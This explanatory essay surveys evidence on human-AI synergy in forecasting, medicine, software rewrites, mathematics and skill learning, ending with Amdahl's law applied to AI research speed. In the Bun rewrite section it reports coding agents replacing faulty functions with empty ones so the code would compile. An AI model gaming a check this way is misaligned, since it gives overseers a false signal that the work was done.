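In forecasting tournaments, everyone answers before the outcome exists, so it can't be in an AI's training data. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has six times compared a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the best AI systems, or bots. The bots have no access to the professionals' forecasts. For yes-or-no questions, each team's answer is the median of its members' probabilities.

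The scores are logarithmic, so a 20-point lead on a yes-or-no question means the professionals gave the actual outcome a probability about 1.2 times as high as the bots did.

| Tournament | Professionals' lead per question | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | 11.3 | 0.7 to 21.8 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | 8.9 | −1.0 to 18.8 |
| First quarter 2025 | 17.7 | 7.0 to 28.3 |
| Second quarter 2025 | 20.0 | 11.4 to 28.6 |
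| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | −2.4 to 4.9 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | includes zero (p = 0.935) |

The last row comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and the intervals come from two earlier analyses, one by Metaculus and one called *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026). The professionals' lead showed no sign of shrinking for a year, and then almost all of it disappeared between the summer of 2025 and the following spring. Someone who had fitted a trend to the first four tournaments would have expected the lead to last.

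Individual professionals have kept more of their advantage over the bots than the team scores suggest. In the spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, but by the summer only four did.

The Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots, shows a similar change. In summer 2025, a simple bot run by Metaculus came 37th out of 551. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot called laertes was leading the summer Cup on 20 August 2026, with people second and third. AFP reported that AI systems held the top two places when the Cup ended in September. De Neufville, a forecaster, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but he has changed his mind. He also works with a company that makes a forecasting bot.

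A second benchmark, ForecastBench, gives a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accuracy. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to extrapolate how they would have done on newer questions.

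The Metaculus professionals' scores may not show how well people forecast alone, either. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that these professionals also use language models. If most of them do, the table is closer to a comparison of human-AI teams with AI alone, and its numbers are closer to a measure of synergy, which would be about 20 points in mid-2025 and roughly zero a year later. This reading is only a possibility, because Metaculus doesn't record how much AI each professional used.

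### Does mixing the forecasts still help?

AI clearly helps ordinary forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant built on GPT-4-Turbo made forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. The experiment leaves open whether the assistant alone would have done better than people using it.

The best evidence of synergy uses market prices in place of individual people. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) compares an AI system with the prices on a prediction market, where traders buy and sell bets on events. It measures both by Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. On 1,610 forecasts about politics, economics and technology, the market scored 0.111 and the AI 0.126. A combined forecast that gave the AI about a third of the weight beat both. On 76 easier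 questions, the AI scored 0.085 and the market 0.096, and showing the AI the market price improved its score to 0.075.

These questions came from 2024 and 2025, and some of the traders may have used AI or been bots. The researchers also ran the test after the events were over, and they estimate that 1.65% of the search results gave the AI information from after the forecast date. The market price still seems hard to improve on. *The copier line*, an analysis of ForecastBench from August 2026, found that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price they had been shown, and that none demonstrably did better.

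The spring Metaculus analysis scored the two teams separately, but the scoring rule itself shows roughly what a mixture would have done. If the professionals gave the actual outcome a probability of p and the bots gave it q, then

ln((p + q) ÷ 2) ≥ (ln p + ln q) ÷ 2

A plain average of two forecasts therefore scores at least as well as the midpoint between their scores, and its advantage over that midpoint grows as the forecasts disagree more. In summer 2026 the midpoint was 0.13 points behind the professionals' score. If that tournament had about 100 shared questions, as the spring one did, the spread in the scores implies that averaging the two teams' forecasts would have beaten both teams by about a point per question. In spring the professionals' lead was larger and the teams disagreed less, and the same calculation puts the average just behind the professionals.

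If the bots keep improving and the professionals don't, a plain average will soon do worse than the bots alone.

People may already add nothing to AI's predictions of how new ventures will do. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a tournament in which people and language models made such predictions. Combining the best human expert with the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave worse predictions than the model alone, and so did every other pairing of a person with a model. The researchers combined the predictions afterwards, so people and models might have done better if they had talked to each other.

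Some people seem to add more than others when they work with AI. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) reports an experiment with 26 three-person teams, 14 of which could use one of four language models. Among those 14 teams, the members' skill predicted accuracy, but the models' benchmark scores did not. With so few teams spread over four models, though, the experiment could easily have missed a difference between the models.

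In forecasting, too, a second opinion can come from another AI instead of a person. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) found in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* that many leading models make nearly the same predictions, so adding more of them helps little. Grok 4 improved the combined forecast more than its own accuracy would suggest, because its errors were less like the other models'. To add anything, a human forecaster now has to offer something that a differently trained AI doesn't, which is harder than differing from a single model.

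All of these scores are for answering questions that somebody else chose. Staff at Metaculus write its questions by hand and define what would count as a yes. A government that wants to know whether a neighbour is preparing for war has to decide which observable events would indicate that, and none of the tournaments scores that skill. Software can already produce simple questions; ForecastBench generates half of its questions from templates and public data. The tournaments don't test whether AI can pick the questions that matter to a decision, so it would be premature to count choosing questions as a lasting human advantage.

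### How long did synergy last?

People working with chess engines had a measured advantage for about nine to twelve years. The equivalent periods in medicine and forecasting look much shorter, although there is less evidence for their dates.

Two and a half years is a reasonable upper estimate of how long doctors could improve AI's written medical advice. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and doctors could still improve the answers of 2024 models but not those of April 2025 models. For diagnosing written cases, there may have been no such period, since no trial has found one and GPT-4, from 2023, already did better alone. No single date fits X-rays and other images. Some small studies found synergy and others didn't, and the radiologists in Agarwal's experiment had useful knowledge that they failed to turn into better diagnoses.

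In forecasting, the period of human-AI synergy has lasted about two years if it began with the first Metaculus comparison in 2024, and it may not be over. But the evidence for synergy at the start is indirect, because nobody scored the same forecasters with and without each new generation of bots.

The medical estimates could also understate what doctors can add to AI. Most of these doctors used an unfamiliar tool for a few hours, whereas the best human-computer chess teams had practised for years.

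## What do people still add in software and mathematics?

In 2026, AI agents rewrote large programs under the direction of one engineer, and AI models refuted a famous hypothesis in computer science, in one case with no human input into the core idea. People did little of the central task in any of these cases. They chose the goal and prepared the tests, or had posed the question years earlier, and then decided whether to accept the result. These projects are closer to ordinary work than the experiments in medicine and forecasting, but they are harder to interpret because nobody repeated them without the people involved.

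### Programmers with and without AI

In the best-known trial of AI coding tools, tasks took 19% longer with AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 experienced developers for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The developers brought 246 tasks from mature projects they had worked on for five years on average, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. Most developers used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20%.

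That result applies to the tools of February to June 2025. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, as developers were switching to agents that work on tasks by themselves. The ten developers who returned from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

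METR thinks the real gain is probably larger, because the experiment lost many of the developers and tasks that AI helps most. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing. Task times were also hard to measure when developers did something else while an agent worked. METR calls the new data very weak evidence for the size of the change and is redesigning the study.

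Developers in the first trial wrongly believed that AI helped them a lot, so people who turn down paid work to avoid programming without it may also be wrong about how much it helps them. The same doubt applies to a separate survey by METR (2026), in which the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents' estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question. They put the increase in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The trial measured a slowdown during a period that included March 2025, though among different people. METR's own staff, who know about that discrepancy, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

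All of this is about augmentation. The two experiments compared developers who could use AI with developers who could not, and neither tested agents working without a developer.

### One engineer and 64 Claudes

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5 to translate 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May. He wanted to eliminate recurring bugs in which the program frees memory twice, too early or never. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run. Sumner estimated that the job would have taken a small team a full year, with no improvements for users in the meantime.

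| Stage | Sumner | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Chose Rust, and chose to translate everything at once while keeping the old structure | No part described |
| Preparation | Discussed translation rules for about three hours and read through the resulting guide | Wrote the guide and analysed how long the program needs each piece of data |
| Trial run | Limited it to three files | Translated, reviewed and corrected them |
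| Translation | Watched the output and had the instructions changed when something went wrong | Translated 1,448 files, at up to 1,300 lines a minute |
| Repair | Told the reviewing agents to reject elaborate workarounds | Fixed about 16,000 compiler errors |
| Testing | Decided that the result was good enough to merge | Cut the number of failing test files from 972 to 23 in two days, then dealt with the rest |

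During the 11 days, Sumner mostly solved problems that were blocking the agents. He rarely needed to correct code himself, because he could change the process that produced it. Two minutes into the full translation, the agents began to overwrite each other's files, so he had Claude rewrite the instructions to forbid the commands responsible. When he asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced the faulty functions with empty ones, which compile. He changed the instructions again, and the agents stopped doing this a few hours later.

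He did not review every line, either. For each change, two other instances of Claude saw only the new code and were told to find what was wrong with it. The final check was Bun's existing test suite, which makes about a million separate checks. The suite is written in TypeScript, so it could test the Rust version as easily as the Zig one. People therefore made much of their contribution before the project started, by writing the old program and the tests that specify what Bun should do.

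The AI work would have cost an outside customer about $165,000, or 31 cents per line of the original, according to Willison (2026). Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has run on the new version since June, and Willison reports that hardly anyone noticed the change. Lockwood (2026) is less impressed in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* By 27 July, Bun had gone 11 weeks without an official release. The number of open pull requests (proposed changes awaiting a decision) from the project's bot had also grown from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days, an increase of about 67 a day, which is more than a small team could read carefully.

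### GitHub's rewrite

GitHub's project was larger and slower than Sumner's. In about 14.5 weeks, GitHub replaced the software that runs its Copilot agent with more than 800,000 lines of Rust. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the team used 128 pull requests and kept releasing new versions throughout. Sumner had replaced everything at once. GitHub ran its existing tests against each new piece. For one part of the program, the engineer Stephen Toub had 15 agent sessions working on separate copies of the code (Downie, *Making the migration affordable*, 2026).

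GitHub advertised the migration of its Copilot runtime to Rust as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, finds this true only in a narrow sense. The engineer, Toub, drove the project and agents wrote most of the code, for about $120,000, but his colleagues built the connections to other software and reviewed the work. GitHub accepted the code after it had passed its tests, although people had read only part of the 800,000 lines.

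In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) thinks the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two, but he also says that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents. If GitHub would never have paid for that much work, the new version was worth less to GitHub than the work would have cost, and the time saved overstates how much more productive AI made the team. The same goes for Bun. METR's respondents may have reported a much larger gain in speed than in value partly because people use AI to take on jobs that were not worth doing before.

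Rewrites also suit agents unusually well. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) recalls that in April 2000 the programmer Joel Spolsky called rewriting from scratch the worst strategic mistake a software company can make, because it takes so much effort and gives customers so little. But the old program settles almost every question about what the new one should do. A new feature has no earlier version to copy, so a person who knows what customers want may have much more to add there.

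### Is review a contribution or a queue?

Microsoft has tried agents on more ordinary work. In May 2025 it began letting GitHub's coding agent propose changes to dotnet/runtime, the millions of lines of code at the core of its .NET programming platform. Over ten months the agent made 878 proposals and the team merged 535 of them, according to a summary on daily.dev. The summary gives a success rate of 67.9%, presumably excluding about 90 proposals that were still open. The rate was 84.7% for cleaning up old code and 54.5% for making code faster. The agent did well on clearly defined mechanical tasks and badly at judging how parts of the program should fit together.

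The agent's success rate rose from 41.7% to about 71% after the team gave it proper setup instructions. The difference is close to a measure of what people add before the agent starts, but the agent itself may also have improved between the earlier and later months.

About two thirds of the agent's changes were merged, which suggests that people also added something by reviewing its work at the end. If most of the rejected changes deserved rejection, the team's code was better than the agent's would have been without review. We can't tell how much better, because the merge rate records what reviewers decided, not whether they were right. The agent's own tests, which made up about two thirds of the lines it added, can't settle this either, because an agent that has misunderstood what the program should do may write a test that enforces the mistake.

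The .NET team found that its bottleneck had moved from writing code to reviewing it, and other companies report the same. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. The developers kept their individual gains from AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster than those gains. At the payments company Stripe, over 1,300 pull requests merged each week are produced by agents and contain no human-written code. Google says that AI generates 75% of its new code and that engineers approve it.

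Each approval also covers a growing amount of code. Epoch AI used AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer, working unaided, would have taken to make each of 7,524 changes to OpenAI's coding agent Codex. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor's merged changes added up to more than 24 hours of estimated work. A person who approves that much in a day can't check it as closely as someone who wrote it could.

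A long queue for review shows that companies require reviewers' approval, but not that the reviewers are useful. To find out whether they are, a company would have to have a person and an AI reviewer judge the same changes separately, then count how often the changes each one approved caused trouble later.

### An algorithm found with no human input

In mathematics there is a clearer case of AI working alone. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with n switches and a list of conditions, each involving three of them. The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches meets every condition. Trying them all takes 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis was that no algorithm can do fundamentally better, meaning that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm needs about 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. The new algorithm needs, apart from a much smaller factor,

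2^O(n · log log n ÷ √(log n)) steps

The fraction log log n ÷ √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every c, which refutes the hypothesis. But the fraction shrinks very slowly, and with base-2 logarithms, ignoring the constant hidden in the O, it is still 0.97 for a million switches.

Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, in 14 million tokens of output. A model at OpenAI found one the same day, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026).

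People contributed a lot before that day, but indirectly. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the hypothesis in 1999, and more than 800 papers have since assumed it or a stronger version, which made it an obvious target. Engineers at the two companies built the models. Afterward, people started by making the proof readable. OpenAI's first version was "completely unreadable", a phrase Novaknown quotes from *Science*, and a team spent ten days rewriting it. Anthropic's researchers also worked with Claude on the presentation. The website that hosts their paper labels it "Human understanding: some parts".

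Other people then simplified it. The companies announced their results on 26 October, and by the 28th Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that they gave up some of the algorithm's speed to make it easier to follow. A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page elementary proof. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes them as saying that the main ideas were their own but that ChatGPT was "invaluable" for exploring definitions and approaches. That looks like a successful human-AI team, though we don't know how simple a proof ChatGPT would have found without them.

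### Understanding and accepting a proof

Checking a proof and understanding it are different skills. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a student verifying every step of a difficult manuscript. When he began to present the steps, his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition, which he didn't have. He tells the story in response to complaints from many readers that the 712 papers OpenAI released on 6 October were badly written. Fortnow notes that people's first drafts are often no clearer. He also thinks Claude writes up proofs better than OpenAI's model, so good exposition may not remain a human speciality for long.

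Much of the checking is already automatic. Both companies translated their proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. Lean guarantees that the proof establishes the theorem in the file, but not that the theorem is the one people had in mind. Somebody still has to read the statement, which Anthropic kept short for this purpose. An outside volunteer, Totó Busnello, read both companies' statements by hand. At Anthropic, AI models compared the Lean version with the printed paper. Another outsider, Carlos Toledo, used Claude agents to formalise how the algorithm's speed on a theoretical machine carries over to an ordinary computer, a step both companies had left informal.

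Most experts accepted the result before people had verified the proof. Fortnow wrote two days after the announcement that he had not verified it but that it was "safe to assume" the hypothesis was false. By then, OpenAI had recruited three leading theorists, including Impagliazzo and Paturi, to verify and study the proof. Their explanation of it may help other researchers more than their confirmation that it is correct.

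Some theorists want universities to reward that kind of work. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) describes guidelines under which hiring committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and test much more thoroughly whether the candidate understands them. The assumption is that AI has made theorems easy to produce, while understanding them is still scarce. Fortnow notes that an AI interviewer could do the testing.

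### From doing to choosing and accepting

In both fields, people have moved from doing tasks to choosing them and deciding whether to accept the results. This division of labour may last, or it may be the final stage before AI does the whole job.

A lasting division of labor is possible even if people aren't better judges than AI. Sumner's choice of Rust depended on how much his team and its users minded crashes and how much disruption they would accept. Those are facts about people, and somebody had to report them. As agents produce more, an hour spent choosing what they should produce becomes more valuable, as does an hour of testing in a laboratory where AI designs the drugs. In pure mathematics, human understanding is a large part of the purpose. Fortnow predicts, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), that the new algorithm will never beat the standard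 method on practical 3-SAT problems. Its value is in what researchers learn from it, and if nobody understood the proof, they would learn little beyond the fact that the hypothesis is false.

But AI already does much of the choosing and accepting in these same cases. Claude wrote Bun's translation guide and reviewed every change. GitHub merged code that no one had read in full. Choosing the Exponential Time Hypothesis as a problem to work on also took little judgement, since people had regarded it as important for 27 years and two companies' models resolved it on the same day. Chess went through a similar stage. The best freestyle players mostly directed their engines and chose between the moves the engines suggested, until engines alone overtook them.

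Experts have also been poor at predicting AI's limits. In 2022, Fortnow dreamed of a system that could fill in the details of his informal proofs, which he thought was a long way off. He admits he failed to imagine that AI would find the proofs itself within five years. He still believes settling P versus NP, the most famous open problem in his field, will take new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own, but he has given up predicting what AI will prove next.

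Accepting looks like the less secure of the two roles, at least where a compiler, a test suite or Lean can do most of the checking. People still have to confirm that the tests or the formal statement specify the right thing, but that takes far less time than reading the work, and Anthropic has already used AI for part of it. Choosing involves both saying what people want, which an AI can ask about but can't settle for them, and predicting which projects will succeed and be worth the cost. AI can learn to make those predictions from results, as it has in forecasting. Sumner's own prediction was too pessimistic, since he did not expect the rewrite to work when he began.

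## Does working with AI make people more able or less?

Chess and Go players have improved since they got strong programs to train against. But people who let an AI do a task for them tend to learn less, and experienced doctors may do worse without AI once they are used to it. Even where people improved, the AI improved much faster.

Changes in people's skill affect how long a team can stay ahead of the AI alone. In the house-price example, the person adds something only while the correlation between their errors and the AI's is below the AI's typical error divided by the person's. If the AI's typical error halves and the person's stays the same, that limit halves. The person would have to halve their own error to keep the limit unchanged, and if their skill declines, the limit falls further.

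### Chess players improved a little

In *Computers and chess masters*, Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) analysed 11.6 million moves from games played between 1985 and 2021. For each year they took the games of the top 20 players, the top 20 under age 20 and the top 20 over 65. They compared the moves with those of the engine Stockfish 16, leaving out the first ten moves of each game and everything after move 60.

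They describe the result as mostly steady improvement over four decades, but the best players' moves were no better in the early 1990s than in 1985. Improvement began in the mid-1990s, as home computers became strong enough to train against, and levelled off in the early 2010s. Between 1995 and 2010, the share of the top 20's moves that matched Stockfish's choice rose by only about 2%. Young players improved suddenly around 1999, but the top 20 never did, even when engines based on neural networks arrived in the late 2010s. Magnus Carlsen called one of these engines, AlphaZero, his "hero", but he had played his most accurate chess around 2012 and 2013, before it existed.

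The top players' accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with the rating of the best engine they could buy or download. This is weak evidence that engines caused the improvement, because any two things that rise over the same decades will be correlated. Players also got the internet and large game databases in those years, and the study has no comparison group without engines. Its authors call their evidence on the 1990s "largely circumstantial".

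They also describe a study with a better comparison, in which Gaessler and Piezunka found that West German chess players, who could buy chess computers in the 1980s, improved more than Soviet players, who could not. The computers helped only players who were weaker than the computers. People may therefore learn most from an AI once it is better than they are, which is also when they can contribute less to the team.

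### Go players improved quickly, then levelled off

AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in March 2016, and free programs of similar strength followed in 2017. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves from the first 60 moves of professional games played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used the program KataGo to estimate how much lower the player's chance of winning was than it would have been with KataGo's choice.

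The quality of professional Go players' moves had barely changed in the 66 years before AI arrived. Afterwards, the average loss in winning chances per move fell by about 0.6 percentage points, comparing each player with their own earlier record. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so by KataGo's estimate, a professional who had improved this much would gain roughly 18 percentage points in winning chances over one who had not.

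Players did more than memorise the program's moves. Their play also improved on the 60% of moves where they chose something different from KataGo, and between moves 21 and 50, by which point nearly every game has reached a position nobody has seen before. Shin and colleagues suggest that AI encouraged players to experiment. The first move that made a game unlike any earlier one was 0.61 points worse than other moves before AI, and only 0.09 points worse after. But each game has only one such move, so these moves can't directly explain much of the overall gain.

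This study also lacks a comparison group without AI, but Bilalić and colleagues summarise an earlier study that has one. Professionals serving in the Korean army had no access to the new programs and did not significantly improve, while their peers did. Military service may also have reduced their practice time, but this comparison is still the best evidence that AI caused the gains.

The improvement seems to have been a one-time gain. In another study that Bilalić and colleagues describe, professional Go players' decisions improved by about two percentage points as they learned from AI, then levelled off in less than two years.

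### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Chess players usually learn from an engine by looking at its moves and working out the reasons themselves. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find ideas in AlphaZero that people did not already have. They searched its internal activity for patterns that separated the line of play it chose from worse lines it had considered. They kept a pattern only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples of it and the pattern fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. Fewer than 2% of the patterns passed both tests.

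Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on 13 of these concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, with no explanation in words, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

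Even the best players in the world could apparently learn something from AlphaZero quickly. However, no control group studied unrelated positions, so the grandmasters may have learned only to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and call the study a proof of concept. The study also doesn't show whether the grandmasters went on to win more games.

### Endoscopists without their AI

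The best-known evidence that AI makes experts worse comes from four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021 to find growths in the bowel. After that, the date of each examination determined whether the AI was on or off. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience.

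| | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

An adenoma is a growth that can turn into cancer. The drop from 28.4% to 22.4% has a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and it remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

The clinics also did many more examinations in the second period, 1,382 compared with 795. Poland had suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed them to take more patients from their waiting lists. Doctors may have hurried, or the new patients may have had fewer growths. Detection with AI on was also lower than it had been before AI was introduced, although that difference could be due to chance. Either the doctors' decline cancelled out the AI's help, or something else reduced detection in both groups.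 The clinic with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, possibly in part because its first period was unusually good. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it, and attention is probably easier to recover than skill. In a letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as inspecting the whole bowel lining, and recommend regular practice with the AI off. The study didn't measure where the doctors' attention went, and Budzyń and colleagues replied that it was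 meant to generate hypotheses rather than settle the question.

The three rates also show that a team's apparent value can depend on the baseline. Detection with AI was 2.9 points higher than when doctors had the AI switched off that winter, but 3.1 points lower than the same doctors' rate before they had ever used it. If people get worse at working alone, augmentation can grow even though the team has not improved.

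### Learning to program with AI

A randomised experiment gives clearer evidence about people who are still learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library new to them. Half could use a GPT-4o assistant that could write the full solution to both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

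Programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need for checking an AI's work. The AI group was about two minutes faster, but that difference could be due to chance.

The results varied widely with how people used the assistant.

| Use of the AI | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
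|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code | 19.5 | 39% |
| Relied on it more and more | 22 | 35% |
| Had it fix errors repeatedly | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 24 | 86% |

The last three groups learned about as much as people without AI, or more, and took no longer. But the participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked good questions might have learned more under any conditions. The groups were also small, with only 26 people divided among six patterns. And the quiz came straight after the tasks, so it can't show whether the AI users would have caught up after a month of working with Trio.

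Other studies of learners have found similar results. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help did worse once it was removed, though people who ask for help may differ from those who don't. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found in 2025 that generative AI "without guardrails" can harm how well school students learn mathematics (cited in *Mentorship, Interrupted*, 2026). *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes that in experiments, people repeatedly do better work with AI but are afterwards no better, or worse, at working without it. The paper does not claim that AI is eroding skills across society. Companies' data measure how much people use AI, not what they learn from it.

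### Practice or substitute?

Whether people gained or lost skill probably depended on what they used AI for. Chess and Go players study with an engine and then compete without one, so they have a strong reason to understand its moves. The programmers in the experiment were told to finish as fast as they could, and the tasks didn't require them to understand the code.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) finds some support for this among 10,419 competitive programmers between 2018 and 2025. The researchers looked for signs of AI use in the programmers' practice records. Stronger signs were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those linked to the teams for two major contests that ban AI. Among newer programmers who reached one of these contests, a shift towards the AI style of practice was associated with better results there. The contests may encourage people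 to learn properly, or they may just select those who already do. The study was observational, so it can't fully separate these explanations.

Most jobs have no equivalent of a contest without AI. An employer who wants staff to keep improving may have to set aside some work for them to do without AI, and pay for the extra time it takes.

### People improved at an eighth of the engines' speed

Chess ratings let us compare how fast the best human and the best engine improved, because both climbed the same part of the scale at different times. These figures come from Bilalić and colleagues and count only engines that were available to players.

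| | Best human | Best engine |
|---|---|---|
| Rated about 2720 | 1985 | 2002 |
| Rated 2872 | 2013 | 2006 |
| Time taken | 28 years | 4 years |
| Points gained per year | 5 | 40 |

The comparison is rough, because engines are rated mostly on games against other engines, and human ratings can drift without any change in skill. But these problems can't easily explain a factor of about seven or eight. Top human ratings have also stopped rising. Carlsen's highest rating, 2882 according to ChessBase's *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development*, is only 31 points above Kasparov's 1999 peak. Stockfish 16 is rated above 3550, so Carlsen would expect to score about one point in 57 games against it.

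A simple calculation shows how much human learning can extend the period of synergy. Suppose people stop adding anything once the AI is G rating points ahead of them. If the AI gains a points a year and people gain h, the period from equality to that point lasts

T = G ÷ (a − h)

Engines gaining 40 points a year take ten years to build a 400-point lead if people don't improve. If people gain 5 points a year, it takes about 11.4 years. People would have to gain 20 points a year to double the original ten years, and 40 to stop the lead from growing at all.

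Go had hardly any such period. Bilalić and colleagues put the best program before DeepMind's at a rating of about 2000, when the best human was close to 4000. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that AlphaGo Zero then reached 5185. The professionals improved unusually fast, but the AI was already more than 1,200 points ahead of them.

### Learning from the AI is not enough

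The rating calculation holds G fixed, but people can learn to work better with AI. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch found that skill at chess and skill at using chess engines are different. Someone who learns where an AI goes wrong can remain useful at a larger rating gap, provided they find out when they were right. But some of that knowledge goes out of date with each new version of the AI.

Learning from the AI itself helps less than it seems to. Someone who learned everything they know from the AI would reproduce its estimate with some mistakes of their own added. They could do the job well alone, for example if the AI broke down, but they could not improve on the AI's estimate, however well they learned.

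The studies of chess and Go can't show whether players learned anything beyond this, because they all score people by how closely they match a program's choices or its estimate of the best move. A person who found a better move than the program would usually be scored lower for it.

For synergy to last, people would have to keep learning things the AI doesn't know, as fast as it improves. A doctor who follows up her own patients might do that as long as the AI can't learn from the same patients.

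## How fast can AI progress go if people stay in the loop?

If people must always do a fixed share of AI research, AI can speed up the rest, but this gives only a one-time gain, though it may be large and sudden. Progress can keep accelerating only if the share of research that needs people keeps shrinking or AI's work can easily replace theirs. Forecasts of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, differ so much largely because forecasters disagree about how fast that share will shrink.

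### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to work out how much a faster part speeds up a whole machine. It works equally well for a job that people and AI share. If people have to do a share h of the work and AI does the rest s times as fast, then

speed-up of the whole job = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

Suppose a research project used to take 100 hours, and 10 of those hours need a person. If AI does the other 90 hours of work 20 times as fast, that work takes 4.5 hours. The whole project then takes 14.5 hours, so it goes about 6.9 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI would leave the person's 10 hours, so the project can never go more than 10 times as fast. In general, the limit is 1 ÷ h, where h is the share of the original hours that need a person.

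| Share people must do | AI 5 times as fast | AI 20 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 4.8 | 16.8 | 50.3 | 100 |

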